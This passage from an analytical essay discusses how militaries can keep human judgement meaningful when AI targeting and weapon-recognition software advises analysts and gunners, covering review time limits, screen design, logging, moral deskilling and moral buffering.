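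They accept that reflection machines are unsuitable when a person has only seconds to decide, and that users may start answering the questions out of habit. To prevent this, they propose unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the user wrote. A language model could generate these, but over months the user and the model might adapt to each other until the questions became easy. Too many defeaters could overload users or teach them to dismiss every warning.

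Users may also treat the absence of a warning as clearance, as some Central Command staff reportedly did with Maven. A better screen would list the checks the software could not make, such as "no image of this site since 2018".

### Rules for a targeting staff

Holding people accountable for their overall performance or accuracy is one of the few procedural remedies with experimental support. In a study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants who were accountable in this way made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who were accountable for a different part of the task or for nothing. Other researchers, they report, are more sceptical about accountability. But the result gives a command some reason to judge analysts by the accuracy of their decisions, including correct refusals. Judging them by the number of targets they produce, as reportedly happened in Gaza,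 encourages them to put output ahead of accuracy.

Limiting the number of targets each analyst reviews protects the time needed for accurate reviews. If a full review takes 20 minutes, an analyst can do 24 in an eight-hour shift with no breaks or difficult cases. A limit of 18 leaves two hours spare. Three analysts could then handle 50 nominations a day, but if one were ill, the other two could review only 36, and 14 would have to wait. A commander who wanted all 50 reviewed might raise the limit and cut each review to about 14 minutes. The rule therefore needs to set a minimum review time as well as a maximum number of targets, and it needs a senior officer who accepts the delay. This is only arithmetic, and a trial would have to show whether analysts use the protected time to check targets.

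Commands could also require a slower review wherever civilians are likely to be present. Greipl thinks time limits and other rules that make people engage critically with a system's output may reduce the risks but are "unlikely to be sufficient", because assumptions enter the system long before anyone reviews a target. The rule also depends on accurate information about where civilians are. A command relying on the database that listed the Minab school as a military facility would have given the school the fast review. A safer rule would make the slow review the default and allow the fast one only for targets with a recent image and a second independent source.

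A right to refuse is of little use if refusing is much more work than agreeing. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that when an organisation demands a detailed justification for every departure from the software's recommendation, people gradually stop disagreeing. An army could require one sentence of explanation for each approval and each refusal, which would take perhaps 30 seconds. It could also forbid superiors from marking an analyst down for a refusal that was reasonable on the evidence, though a commander could still quietly promote someone more agreeable. The right should not protect an analyst who refuses everything, because missed attackers also kill people.

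Logs can reveal some of these problems afterwards. A useful log records the software version, what the user saw, and the order in which he opened records, gave his own answer, saw the recommendation and made his final decision. The computer can record all this without taking any of his time. The order shows investigators whether he was wrong from the start or gave up a correct answer. However, logs can increase deference if auditors only ask why users overruled the software, so auditors should also examine a random sample of agreements.

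### The gunner's screen and orders

The gunner can't spend 20 minutes on each person, but a shorter version of these safeguards could fit on his screen. The times here are rough estimates that an army would have to test.

| Change | Extra seconds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes appear round all handheld objects, at first without words | 0 | Boxes clutter the picture in a crowd |
| The gunner presses "weapon", "no weapon" or "unclear" | 2 | He presses "unclear" every time |
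| The label appears: "possible rifle, about 1 in 3 right here" | 1 | The number is out of date |
| The screen enlarges the original picture of the hands | 2 | He stops watching the people nearby |
| If his answer and the label differ, the screen asks "What else could it be?" | 3 | He dismisses the question by habit |
| He asks the patrol what the person is holding | 8 | The patrol can't see, or repeats the label |
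| The system logs each step | 0 | Nobody reads the log |

The boxes also have to go around harmless objects. If they appeared only around suspected weapons, a box would in effect label the object a "rifle" before the gunner had answered.

The call to the patrol takes half of the 16 seconds but is probably worth it. In the earlier example, a scout's independent report of a rifle raised the chance that there was one from 32% to 81%, while a report of no rifle would lower it to 5%. The gunner should ask "What is he holding?" rather than "Can you confirm the rifle?", because the scout would learn from the second question what the software has concluded.

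A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 22 metres in the 16 seconds that the full sequence takes. The software flags 140 of every 1,000 people, so using the full sequence for all of them would take about 37 minutes, during which the gunner would pay less attention to everyone else. His orders could therefore reserve the full sequence for people who approach the patrol.

The orders should also forbid the gunner to fire on a label alone, and assure him that nobody will punish a reasonable decision to wait. They must let him skip every step when somebody aims a weapon at the patrol, and the screen must never lock the trigger while it waits for an answer. This exception is necessary, but it does not prevent one of the most dangerous mistakes. A gunner who mistook a raised camera for a weapon, as the Australian cadets often seem to have done, would skip the safeguards too. Practice at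 telling cameras from rifles in poor images may protect people carrying cameras better than any prompt.

### Skill and responsibility over the years

A gunner might use such a screen for years. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of moral deskilling, the loss of ethical skill through disuse. As Dobos and colleagues explain the argument, ethical decision-making requires a person to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it and act on the result. A soldier who lets software do much of this may slowly become worse at it, and the loss could persist in civilian life. He would also struggle when the software had no answer or gave a bad one.

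The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from other skills. After the Air France crash, some observers worried that automation had made pilots worse at flying by hand because they rarely had to do it in difficult conditions. Even if they were right, a loss of technical skill doesn't establish that soldiers would lose the ability to recognise a surrender or feel the weight of a decision to kill.

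Moral buffering, an idea from the engineer Mary Cummings, means that a person feels less responsible for a decision because a machine advised it. It could affect a gunner on his first day. Dobos and colleagues describe it as an often unconscious way to avoid guilt, since the gunner can share the blame with the software or with the commanders who authorised its use. He may then check the advice less carefully because he expects to feel less guilty about a mistake.

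The Israeli participants approved the software's recommendations less readily when a strike would kill many civilians. If buffering were strong, one might expect the opposite, since officers would have more guilt to avoid. But nobody died in that experiment, so it is weak evidence against buffering in war. Safeguards could also create a buffer, because a commander who has answered every question from a reflection machine may feel that the procedure made the decision. To counter this, he should record in his own words why he thinks the strike is justified.

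Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more optimistic about what people can contribute, even when nobody can trace how a system reaches its outputs. They argue that an experienced operator can get to know such a system much as a handler knows an animal, and learn to recognise signs that it is near its limits. A person may also notice details no developer thought to label, such as an enemy soldier bathing or enjoying the sun, and ask whether to attack him.

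They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. They propose that a commander leave an opaque system switched off by default, and delegate a task to it only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before making all the critical decisions. They think this would also limit deskilling, because people would keep making most decisions themselves. If 100 is full judgement and 0 is none, a commander who has delegated anything should end the day near 0, because having judgement left over would mean she delegated too early.

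Wood and Rebera argue for this but do not test it. The weakest part of their argument is the idea of finishing near 0, which leaves nothing for an emergency at the end of the day. Tired people may also misjudge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera admit they have no sure way to protect a skill that people always delegate first.

Their case for trained intuition is stronger, but intuition needs feedback, and a gunner in the field seldom learns whether a label was right. Exercises can provide that feedback because the trainers know what each person was holding. If some exercises ran without labels, the army could also check every year whether he still identified objects as well on his own. An identification score would not measure restraint, however. Trainers could add scenarios in which an enemy soldier walks away with his rifle slung and record how often gunners let him go, but they would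 first have to decide whether letting him go less often was a loss of skill.
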